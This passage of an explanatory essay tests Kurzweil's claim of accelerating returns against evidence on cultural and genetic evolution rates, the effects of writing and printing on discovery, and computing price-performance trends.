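At 477 darwins, arrowheads would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁷ in a million years. No trait keeps up such a rate, so comparing rates measured over different lengths of time can mislead. Over a long interval, increases and decreases partly cancel out. Many traits also change for a while and then stop, because a much larger or smaller version would not work. If a trait grows by 5% in ten years and then stays the same, its rate is 4,879 darwins over those ten years but only 49 darwins over a thousand years.

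Rates of change appear slower when measured over longer intervals. Biologists found this pattern in animals decades ago, and *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) showed that it also holds for artefacts. In Perreault's data, shortening the interval from 1,000 years to 10 raises the measured rate about 16-fold, even if culture has not sped up at all. Archaeologists usually have to measure older periods over longer intervals, so older cultures seem to have changed more slowly than they did. Perreault concludes that this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record. To support Kurzweil's law, the record would have to show acceleration even after correcting for this effect.

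### Artefacts against animals

Perreault collected 573 rates of change for 32 features of mostly North American artefacts and buildings, such as the length of arrowheads and spear points, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out animals in laboratories or in places that people had disturbed. Without any correction, the rates for artefacts and buildings averaged 4,709 darwins and those for animals 3,187.

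To correct for the interval, he plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of the time over which it applied. He then fitted one line to the artefacts and another to the animals, using a model that allowed for some studies contributing many more rates than others. The lines give typical rates at any interval, including the three in the table.

| Interval | Animals, in darwins (total change) | Artefacts, in darwins (total change) | Artefacts relative to animals |
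|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 (1.5%) | 21,989 (2.2%) | 1.5 times as fast |
| 100 years | about 380 (4%) | about 1,390 (15%) | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 years | 61 (6%) | 349 (42%) | 5.7 times |

The lines meet at an interval of about a month and the gap widens at longer intervals, so how much faster culture changes depends on the interval. Some of the animals' rapid changes could be direct responses to food or weather that involve no genetic change and don't last, which may explain part of the widening.

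Many of the animals whose rates were measured over short intervals live for only months, so they are poor stand-ins for humans. Perreault therefore recalculated the rates per generation, counting 20 years as one generation for artefacts and leaving out fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. On his fitted lines, artefacts change roughly 35 to 40 times as fast as animals per generation. This is closer to the comparison that matters for people, who without cultural change would have to wait for their genes to change.

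The true gap may be larger still. When artefacts at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants changed their ways or new people moved in. Perreault used only cases that looked continuous, so he probably missed some of the fastest changes. He also measured only the sizes of objects, and laws, customs or beliefs may change at different rates.

### Songs, novels and cars

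Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in "The pace of modern culture" (2020). Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) describes their four sets of data: American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, novels from 1840 to 1890, articles in the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008, and car models sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010. According to Scientific American, the samples included 17,094 songs and 2,210 car models. The researchers tracked the musical content of the songs, the topics of the novels and articles, and the body sizes of the cars. These traits changed at about the same rate as those of a dozen kinds of animal, including Darwin's finches and peppered moths.

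ZME Science reports that about a quarter of the cultural traits kept returning to an average, so their changes didn't last. Leroi suspects that people like moderate novelty, which lets a style drift but makes sudden departures unpopular.

Perreault objected that the animals in this study have generations of about a year. If moths lived as long as people, they would evolve far more slowly, so culture that changes as fast as moths do changes much faster than human biology. Leroi accepted that even the slowest cultural traits in the study change faster than human biology. But he defended the comparison, arguing that a new song can inspire others within about a year, so a generation of songs is about as long as a generation of moths.

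Both results can therefore be right. Lambert and colleagues compared rates in calendar time, where Perreault's gap is small over short intervals. At 50 years, the length of the song record, his lines differ by a factor of only about three. The dozen animals also changed unusually fast, since the researchers took them to mark the upper limits of biological change, and this could easily close a threefold gap.

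Neither study included computers or phones. Leroi expects that computers change very fast compared with animals, so his result does not apply to the technology Kurzweil relies on most.

### Whether culture sped up human genetic evolution

Culture can also alter the pace of genetic evolution. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, as they grow up. *Does Culture Prevent or Drive Human Evolution?* (National Humanities Center, 2009) explains that adults who can digest it are much more common in populations with a history of drinking milk. After people domesticated cattle, natural selection favoured those who could digest the milk.

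The anthropologist John Hawks and his colleagues argued in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007) that such cases were part of a general speed-up. In the genomes of living people, they found hundreds of variants that had appeared within the last 40,000 years and quickly become common, which is unlikely unless a variant helps its carriers. Scientific American's report on the work puts the recent pace of evolution at 10 to 100 times the long-term average.

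They then tested whether the rate could always have been this high. When a useful variant spreads to everyone, the neighbouring DNA spreads with it, which wipes out the variation in that region. If selection had acted at the recent rate throughout human evolution, people would have at most a tenth of the genetic variation they have now. The researchers concluded that selection had accelerated.

They proposed two causes. Farming and migration exposed people to new foods, diseases and climates, and the human population grew more than a hundredfold. If a useful mutation occurs once in 10 million births, it appears about once in 1,000 generations in a population with 10,000 births per generation, but about once in ten generations with a million births. As in Kremer's model of technology, a larger population produces more new variants, even if nothing else changes.

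Hawks's later essay *How human evolution has been speeding up* acknowledges that the 2007 estimate was rough. The method assumed too simple a history of human populations, which may have made selection look more common than it was. But it also missed selection on variants that were already old, which would have made selection look less common.

Ancient DNA allows a more direct test, because researchers can track how common a variant was over time. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for variants whose frequency kept moving in one direction, beyond what migration and mixing could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted in the last 10,000 years, and estimated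 the real number to be at least 3,800. Their method is stricter than earlier ones, and only 18 of the 38 places that previous scans had identified outside one complicated region of immune genes passed it.

Hawks regards this as confirmation of his theory, but Akbari and colleagues are more cautious. If selection had been this widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, there should by now be many variants that everyone in one population has and everyone in another lacks, but there are only a handful. One explanation is that selection intensified as people took up farming and lived in larger groups. Selection on immune and blood traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before it, which supports this explanation.

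The other explanation is that selection often changed direction. For example, a variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% of gene copies between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Reversals like this make selection look strong over a few thousand years and weak over a hundred thousand, even if its pace has not increased. The same effect distorts rates measured in darwins.

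Some speed-up seems likely, given the evidence from the Bronze Age, but its size is uncertain. Directional selection also accounts for only about 2% of all changes in the frequency of genetic variants, and the rest came from chance, migration and fluctuating selection. Even a large speed-up would give little support to Kurzweil's law, because culture, a newer information carrier, affected DNA, an older one, instead of speeding up the arrival of the next carrier. Farming and population growth are also not information carriers, although people needed culture to pass farming on.

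### Whether culture is replacing genetic adaptation

Culture can also solve a problem before genetic evolution does. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) call this cultural pre-emption. Caesarean sections, for example, save mothers and babies who would once have died in childbirth. This weakens selection against the traits that make birth dangerous, and women born by Caesarean are slightly more likely to need one themselves. Waring and Wood propose that as such solutions accumulate, culture is gradually replacing genes as the main way humans inherit adaptations.

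Their case rests largely on speed. In a preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, they use an equation from animal breeding, in which the change in a trait per year is

*h*²*S*/*G*.

Here *h*² is the share of variation that the next generation inherits, *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, and *G* is the length of a generation. If *h*² and *S* are the same for both, a skill that people pass on after one year changes 25 times as fast as a genetic trait passed on after 25 years. But they can differ. Waring and Wood note that learning from many people at once would tend to reduce *S*, while copying only the most successful would raise it.

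The 2021 review also cites Lambert and colleagues as evidence that culture changes faster on comparable scales, but that study found similar rates. The claim still holds if culture is compared with human genes, as Leroi accepted.

The slow start of toolmaking, described earlier, is harder to fit into the theory. Waring and Wood take it as strong evidence that genes once limited culture. They argue that the limit weakened as people evolved to learn better from each other. If so, culture could advance only as fast as genes allowed for most of its history.

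In 2025 they developed the theory in the journal *BioScience*. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* adds the example of eyeglasses, which correct poor sight that people once had to live with. It also reports their view that the shift is accelerating and that humans may eventually evolve mainly as societies rather than as individuals.

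Nobody has yet measured this acceleration. The preprint suggests an index, which is the variation in a trait explained by culture divided by the variation explained by culture and genes together. If culture explains 30% and genes 20%, the index is 0.6, and it should rise over time if the theory is right. However, a vaccine that everyone receives explains none of the differences between people, even though it protects them all, so the index could miss culture's largest effects.

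Ancient DNA also complicates the idea that cultural evolution replaced genetic evolution. Selection acted on hundreds of genes during the same 10,000 years in which farming, cities and states spread. Culture apparently solved some problems while creating new ones, such as crowd diseases, to which people adapted genetically. Modern medicine may now pre-empt more genetic adaptation, but it is too recent for ancient DNA to test this.

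### Fast change and improvement

The measurements support the claim that culture changes faster than genes in a long-lived animal like a human, but they don't show that this is true of every organism. The bacteria described earlier, which had to keep switching form, evolved each new form within days. Culture let people change about as fast as short-lived animals while keeping the long childhoods in which they learn.

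These rates also don't measure whether things get better. Perreault ignored the direction of change, so a pot whose wall doubles in thickness counts the same as one whose wall halves. Underwood, Long and colleagues, in *You say you found a revolution*, question whether the measured distance between two songs is what people mean by cultural change. Culture can therefore change quickly without being cumulative, or improve while its measured rate of change is low. The general topics in the *British Medical Journal* changed little in half a century, while the treatments for many of the same diseases improved greatly.

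## Whether writing and printing sped up discovery

Writing and printing reached different places at different times, so researchers can compare people who had them with people who didn't. This makes it easier to test whether these carriers sped up discovery than to test the same claim for DNA or speech.

### What writing adds to speech

A written record can outlast its author, keep figures and wording exact, and hold more than anyone could remember. In the second century BC, the Greek astronomer Hipparchus compared his measurement of the star Spica's position with one that Timocharis had recorded about 150 years earlier. The star had moved about two degrees relative to the equinox. It moves less than a degree in a lifetime, which was hard to detect with the instruments of the time, and spoken tradition was unlikely to preserve the exact figures from earlier measurements.

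For the first few centuries of writing, officials used it mainly to keep track of goods, not for science. The oldest known texts are clay tablets from the late fourth millennium BC, found at Uruk in southern Mesopotamia. Most record amounts of grain, livestock and labour, and most of the rest are word lists for training scribes.

### Record-keeping and the size of states

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, examined how record-keeping and the size of societies grew together. Their data came from Seshat, a database of historical societies, and covered 285 societies in 30 regions, from Neolithic villages to empires just before industrialisation. Earlier researchers had condensed the data into nine measures. Four describe scale, such as population and territory, and the others include writing, types of text, money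 and government.

All nine measures tend to rise together, so a single score for overall complexity accounts for 77% of the variation. A second score, which accounts for another 6%, is high when a society has a lot of writing, texts and money for its level of complexity, and low when it is large but keeps few records. As complexity rises, the second score on average falls, then rises, then falls again, so societies seem to grow first, then improve their record-keeping, then grow further.

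Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. Upper Egypt was near the first in about 3600 BC. The Kansai region of Japan crossed the second between AD 400 and 500, and within another century it had a national treasury and a formal law code. Shin and colleagues suggest that a society can outgrow its methods of keeping records, and that better methods then let it grow again. If so, writing was partly a result of growth as well as a cause of it.

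The study measures the size and organisation of societies, not their discoveries, so it tests the speed claim only indirectly. Shin and colleagues also identified the thresholds mainly by inspecting graphs. The societies weren't independent of one another either, since Japan took its script from China.

The Americas fit the pattern poorly. The sample covers only six regions there and leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs. Most of the six never reached the first threshold, perhaps because they had few animals that could carry loads. The Inca state crossed both thresholds despite a very low score for record-keeping. It used knotted cords called quipus instead of writing, so a large state needed some way to keep records but not necessarily a script.

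### Books before and after the press

In *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimated how many books western Europe produced from the sixth to the eighteenth century. Output grew by about 1% a year on average, doubling roughly every 70 years, and much of this growth came before Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450. Scribes made about 5 million manuscripts in the fifteenth century, while printers made more than 200 million books in the sixteenth. After this jump, growth slowed again, and output only about doubled in each of the next two centuries. Buringh and van Zanden think the rise after 1450 probably came from cheaper books and higher literacy.

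AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* considers the early price records too sparse to be meaningful, but later research has supplied some of the missing data. Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, collected book prices from sales between 1460 and 1618 and measured them in days of a labourer's wages. Prices fell by 2.4% a year, or about 97% over 150 years. Among books with similar contents and physical features, they fell by 1.7% a year, or about 92%.

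The first figure is larger partly because the books changed. According to *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), printers had reason to make shorter and simpler books for poorer and less literate readers. Competition mattered too. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report on LSE's business blog that prices in a city fell by 25% when another printer set up there.

### Cities with and without presses

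*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) tests whether printing had wider economic effects by comparing the growth of European cities. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of the 1,811 cities. Over the next century, these cities grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without an early press, though they had not grown significantly more in the century before.

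Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of printing on growth. Making durable type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the first known published instructions appeared in 1540. Most early printers had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had, so cities closer to Mainz were more likely to have a press by 1500. If distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing, Dittmar could use it to separate the effect of a press from a city's other advantages.

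The calculation has three steps:

1. Each time the distance from Mainz rose by a factor of 2.7, the chance of having an early press fell by about 6 percentage points.
2. Over the same increase in distance, a city's growth from 1500 to 1600 fell by about 0.03 on a logarithmic scale.
3. If the missing presses explain all the missing growth, one press is worth 0.03 divided by 0.06, or about 0.5. Without rounding, the estimate is 0.58, which means 78 percentage points of extra growth.

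This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's relative size. Dittmar also tried distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts the whole method of using distance from Mainz. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost any point can appear to matter. Zhao simulated outcomes that depended only on distance from one random point, then tested whether distance from a different random point seemed to explain them. The second distance was statistically significant in 94% of trials. Zhao also notes that presses had reached more than 120 cities by 1480, so distance from Mainz was probably not much of a barrier by then.

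Dittmar answers part of this objection with his tests with other cities and his finding that distance from Mainz had no significant relation to growth before 1500. The 20-point difference is still more secure than the 78-point estimate, although it is less certain that printing caused it.

Ports with an early press grew to about four times the size they would otherwise have reached, while inland cities gained little or nothing. The estimate for ports comes from only 45 cities, 16 of them with presses. Dittmar attributes the difference to printed manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022), in *Technology of cultural transmission I*, object that technical knowledge can't explain why so many early books were religious. They suggest that books also taught moral rules that helped strangers trust each other in large markets.

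Under either explanation, cities could grow without anyone discovering anything new. Italian merchants, for example, had used double-entry bookkeeping for well over a century before the first printed description of it appeared in 1494.

### Whether print made knowledge reliable

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that printing helped people make discoveries. Scholars who had once travelled to see a few manuscripts could now compare many books side by side, notice contradictions and combine ideas from different fields. Print also gave readers in different cities the same text, diagrams and tables, so they could report errors for correction in the next edition.

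Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. Peter Stallybrass, a book historian, writes that most scholars in the field think Johns has discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Printers often corrected the type partway through a run and still sold the uncorrected sheets, so copies of the same edition could differ. Piracy was common too. Dittmar's 2019 paper quotes a 1496 complaint from Venice that rival printers stole proofs and published their own editions first. In 1610, the year Galileo published his first telescope observations, a Frankfurt printer issued an unauthorised edition with crude pictures of the Moon.

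Johns's objection weakens some parts of Eisenstein's argument more than others. Readers need accurate copies to correct a star table together, and accuracy depended on careful printers and on authors who checked their work. But readers with many books can compare and combine ideas even if some of the books contain mistakes, so cheap books were enough for that part of her mechanism.

The book trade also gave printers a reason to look for new material. Pettegree, in *Print and the Reformation*, notes that the scholars who first welcomed printing wanted more and cheaper books but did not know how to make the business profitable. By 1472, Italian printers had produced more classical texts than they could sell. As Dittmar explains, competition then pushed printers towards different kinds of books, and scientific titles increasingly advertised their contents as new.

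### Printing and the growth of science

Distance from Mainz can't be used to test whether printing helped science, because most scientific work took place in cities that would have had an early press however far from it they were. Dittmar instead collected thousands of salary records from seven Italian universities to compare how they rewarded science before and after printers arrived in Italy around 1470.

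| Professors | Average pay, 1400–1474 | Average pay, 1475–1599 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 2.1 times a skilled worker's wage | 3.9 times |
| Other subjects | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |

The share of courses on scientific subjects had been falling slightly before printing and rose afterwards. Professors' pay also tended to rise after they published on science or mathematics. Dittmar attributes this to print letting scholars become famous far from home, which led universities and rulers to compete to hire them. Other changes during the Renaissance might explain the higher pay, but the trend had favoured teachers of rhetoric, poetry and classical languages before printing and turned towards science only afterwards.

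Dittmar also counted scientists and inventions across about 2,200 European cities. Both counts were roughly flat from 1200 to 1450 and then rose steadily. The increase was greatest in cities with universities or royal courts, and in regions divided among many rulers. In university cities, the chance of having at least one known scientist in a given half-century rose 18 percentage points more than elsewhere. Before 1450, such places had shown no clear lead.

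These results are preliminary, and they depend heavily on timing because almost every university city soon had a press. The counts may also be biased, because printed books are more likely to survive than manuscripts. Historians may know of more scientists after 1450 partly because more of their work has survived. The same bias could affect any count of discoveries that spans a change in information carrier.

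### Why printing had a different result in China

China had printing centuries before Europe. The oldest dated printed book, a Buddhist scroll made from carved wooden blocks, is from 868. Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024) dates Chinese movable type to around 1000. Learning flourished under the Song dynasty (960–1279), when printers also issued medical and farming books, but nothing like Europe's scientific revolution followed.

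One technical explanation is that printing Chinese requires thousands of different characters, which made movable type expensive, so most printers kept carving whole pages into wood. But woodblock printing was also cheap. The Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived in China from 1582 until his death in 1610, was struck by how many books there were and how little they cost. China had cheap books but no scientific revolution, which suggests that cheap books alone were not enough to set one off.

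Other explanations concern what scholars could gain from new ideas. Dittmar cites the economic historians Eric Jones and Joel Mokyr, who stress that Europe was divided into many states. A ruler who disliked a theory couldn't suppress it everywhere, and rulers competed for talent. Galileo, for instance, left his university post in Padua to work for the rulers of Florence. In China, a single government usually had more control, although the Song shared the region with rival states for most of their rule.

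The economist Justin Yifu Lin points instead to the examinations for government posts, which rewarded mastery of the Confucian classics. Ambitious students therefore had good reason to spend years on those texts rather than on mathematics or experiments. Under this system, cheaper books would mainly have helped more people prepare for the examinations.

Comparing two civilisations can't show which of these differences mattered most. But in Europe, science grew most where there were universities, courts and rival rulers, which makes the institutional explanations more believable. China shows that printing was not enough by itself, though it may still have sped up discovery where people had reasons to pursue it.

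### Cheap reprints and patent libraries

Modern cases give clearer evidence because access to stored knowledge changed for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 1942 the United States government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. Biasi and Moser found in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* that the price of these books fell by 25%.

To measure the effect on research, Biasi and Moser compared the reprinted books with Swiss books in chemistry and mathematics, as they explain in an article for the Cato Institute. Copyright Evidence's *Biasi and Moser (2018)* describes a version of their data with 334 reprinted books and 1,683 Swiss ones. They also compared scientists in the English-speaking world with scientists elsewhere, whom the American reprints should have helped less.

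The American Economic Association reports that each reprinted book gained an extra 0.202 English-language citations a year, a 67% increase from about 0.3 to 0.5. The cheaper copies also reached less wealthy libraries, and Biasi and Moser found that citations rose most in places that gained access to them. The number of new PhDs also grew more in areas close to the books, and more American patents used knowledge from them, which suggests that scientists weren't only swapping one source for another. The benefits were particularly strong in mathematics, where researchers need little equipment.

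Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger (2021) studied a similar change in access to patents. Before the internet, American inventors often had to travel to a library to read patents. The patent office expanded its network of these libraries between 1975 and 1997, so the researchers could compare regions that gained one with similar regions that didn't. After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20%. Inventors also made more use of ideas from outside their region, which suggests they were learning from the patents they read.

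These two studies provide the best evidence that easier access to recorded knowledge causes more research and invention. In both cases the information already existed in print, so the gains came from wider access and not from a new carrier. The readers lived in a country with universities, research companies and a patent system, which helped them turn what they read into new work.

Institutions can also speed up invention when the carrier stays the same. A research summary from CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, reports that invention in Germany accelerated after the modern research university developed there in the early nineteenth century. By then, German scholars had been using printed books for more than 300 years.

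## Whether computing has improved at an accelerating rate

Every computer has a speed and a price, so researchers can measure progress in computing more directly than they can measure the growth of science after printing. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil collected data on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, fitted a curve to them and extended it into the twenty-first. Researchers can now check that forecast against more than two decades of later data.

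### Kurzweil's formula

The formula gives price-performance as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

For 2000, 20.40/6.00 is raised to the power of 1, so the exponent of 10 is 20.40 − 11.00, or 9.40, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of the curve in each year.

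| Year | Main exponent | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.00 | 0.00001 | 49 months |
| 1950 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 27 months |
| 2000 | 9.40 | 2.5 billion | 14.5 months |
| 2005 | 10.69 | 49 billion | 13.6 months |
| 2023 | 16.03 | 11 quadrillion | 10.9 months |

Exponential growth would give every row the same doubling time and form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase. Kurzweil's double-exponential curve bends upwards on such a chart.

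The growth rate in the formula doubles only every 57 years, whereas Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. According to the formula, the growth rate should have risen by about 25% from 2005 to 2023.

### What Kurzweil's later figures show

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had 18 years earlier, in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. These figures are consistent, since 11,200-fold growth is about 13.5 doublings. But the 2001 formula implies about 220,000-fold growth over the same period, about 20 times as much.

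The formula would have predicted too much growth even without its second exponential. If price-performance had kept growing at the formula's rate for 2005, it would have risen about 60,000-fold. Around 2000, Kurzweil put the doubling time at one year, so by his own figures the doubling time has become longer.

The 2024 book charts the best machines from 1939 to 2023 and describes the result as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. Kurzweil still writes that progress has continued to accelerate. This is true in the sense that each doubling adds more computing power than the last, but the same is true of any exponential growth, and the 2001 essay had claimed that growth was faster than exponential.

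The amount of computing that $1,000 buys also fell short of Kurzweil's forecast. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that his own data for 2023 are about two orders of magnitude below the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he had expected.

A note in the 2001 essay does not seem to explain this gap. In it, Kurzweil assumed that computers after 2000 would mainly do the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. But the last machine in his 2024 data, Google's TPU v5e, is a chip built for neural networks, so the data already include these cheaper calculations. If the 2005 machine was a conventional computer, part of the 11,200-fold gain came from switching to them.

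### Independent measurements

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, starting with arithmetic done by hand. He measured the earliest machines by their speed of addition and recent ones by their performance on standard sets of tasks. He found that the cost of computing fell slowly, if at all, before the Second World War, though he warns of large errors in the early data. The trend broke around 1944, and costs fell rapidly for the rest of the century. By contrast, Kurzweil's smooth curve shows price-performance doubling about every three years between 1910 and 1950.

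Coyle and Hampton extended the record in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). They combined prices with the results of industry-standard tests of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. They also used data on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now train most AI systems. The most recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them.

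The table converts all three sets of growth rates into doubling times.

| Hardware | Period | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds | 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |
| CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
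| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Computing's doubling time lengthened for forty years after the Second World War, shortened sharply in the mid-1980s and lengthened again in the 2000s. Kurzweil fitted his curve in 2001, after some of the fastest growth on record, which helps explain why its upward bend looks so convincing.

Coyle and Hampton attribute the later slowdown to heat. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors into the same area without using more power. After that, heat limited how fast they could run the chips, so designers had to add more processors to each chip. The 21-year figure for CPUs is imprecise, partly because one of the four tests behind it showed costs rising, but the slowdown is clear. From 2000 to 2022, the cost of CPU computing fell roughly a hundredfold, while Kurzweil's formula implies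 a two-million-fold fall.

GPUs partly made up for this slowdown, much as Kurzweil's chain of S-curves would suggest. A new type of chip took over as the old one slowed, and exponential growth continued. But GPUs improved more slowly than the computers of the 1990s, so the switch to GPUs did not produce acceleration.

The AI chip figures also show that a short period can mislead forecasters, because the growth rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. Price-performance grew by an average of 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, but by only 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

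### How the choice of machine and number format changes the result

Kurzweil records the best machine of each period, whereas Epoch AI averages over everything buyers spent. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average AI chip. Part of this advantage arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin.

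The choice also matters when researchers combine different kinds of chip. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing people did on GPUs, so they tried several assumptions. Between 2015 and 2022, the combined price-performance of CPUs and GPUs had a doubling time of 16 years if GPUs did a small share of the computing, and 3.6 years if that share grew quickly.

Number formats can make an even larger difference. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, for example, or less precisely in 16 or 8. Shorter numbers need less storage and less computation, and Epoch AI notes that AI developers have increasingly adopted them. In the comments on the blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a reader lists three peak speeds for the same graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090:

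- about 82 trillion operations per second on its general-purpose units;
- 661 trillion on special units that multiply tables of 8-bit numbers;
- 1,321 trillion on those units if half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

The highest figure is 16 times the lowest, or four doublings without any change in the card. Neural networks that tolerate less precision do benefit from shorter numbers, but work that needs exact figures does not. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the price-performance of GPUs was rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years for 32-bit numbers but had not improved in five years for 64-bit numbers. Chip designers had apparently sacrificed the longer format to improve the shorter one.

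Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. On that measure, the TPU v6e performs 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second for each dollar. If every operation uses 8-bit numbers, $1,000 buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, so even this favourable example falls short by a factor of about 110.

### The case for a faster-than-exponential trend

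Béla Nagy and colleagues (2011) made the best statistical case for acceleration. They studied six long time series on computing, data storage and communication, five of which began in the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject exponential growth with a fixed doubling time but not growth with a shrinking doubling time.

But rejecting a single exponential doesn't establish a double exponential. The test would also reject a single exponential if growth had been slow before 1944 and fast afterwards, with a fixed doubling time in each period. The data also ended before most of the slowdown in CPUs. The long series are less independent than they look. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), Nordhaus's data and the computing data that Nagy's group used both relied heavily on Moravec's earlier list of machines.

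The *Super-Exponential* post defends Kurzweil's curve. It argues that doubling times of two years or more come from studies of a single technology, such as GPUs, which follows its own S-curve, and that only a record spanning several technologies can show the acceleration. The post adds a 2023 AMD graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and judges it to be on trend, with a current doubling time of 0.93 years.

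The point about S-curves is reasonable, but the evidence for the fit is weak. The post fits the curve by eye on a chart that covers more than a century, where a hundredfold error is easy to miss. The AMD card delivers about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for that year.

A former chip designer replied that price-performance had risen a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, but that the next two gains of that size had taken nine and eleven years. These figures suggest a slowdown across several kinds of hardware. They come from a Wikipedia list, though, and AI Impacts had found an earlier version of that list dubious.

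The post also projected that price-performance would rise about a thousandfold between 2023 and 2030 if the double exponential continued, compared with tenfold under exponential growth. If it grew at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2025, it would rise about 16-fold over the same period.

Total computing power supports Kurzweil more strongly. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites Hilbert and López's estimates that the world's computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Its doubling time fell from about 16 months to 12. But total capacity also rises when people buy more machines, so these figures don't show that the technology itself improved at an accelerating rate. They do fit Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which better technology attracts more money.

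### The researchers behind Moore's law

The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. He later predicted a slower pace, and the law now usually means a doubling about every two years. Kurzweil treats chips as the fifth in a series of computing methods, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

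Chip makers kept chip density growing at about 35% a year by doing far more research (Bloom and colleagues, 2017). In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate that doubling the density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 version of the paper, they estimate that research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by 6.8% a year.

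These figures give a rough value for the feedback exponent φ in the equation described earlier, d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^φ *L*^λ. Let *A* be chip density and *L* the number of researchers, and suppose at first that λ is 1. Then:

1. The growth rate of *A* is *cA*^(φ−1)*L*, so research productivity is *cA*^(φ−1).
2. If *A* grows by 35% a year, research productivity falls by 35% × (1 − φ) a year.
3. Setting this equal to 6.8% gives 1 − φ = 0.19, so φ is about 0.8.

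If researchers duplicate much work and λ is only 0.5, φ rises to about 0.9. φ stays below 1 for any positive λ, because the number of researchers grew while the growth rate did not.

Kurzweil's double exponential requires φ to be 1 while resources grow. If φ and λ were both 1, eighteen times as many researchers would have made chip density grow eighteen times as fast, doubling about every six weeks. With φ at 0.8, the growing number of researchers was just enough to keep growth steady. If their number had stayed at its early-1970s level, density would have risen about 1,100-fold over the next four decades instead of about three-million-fold.

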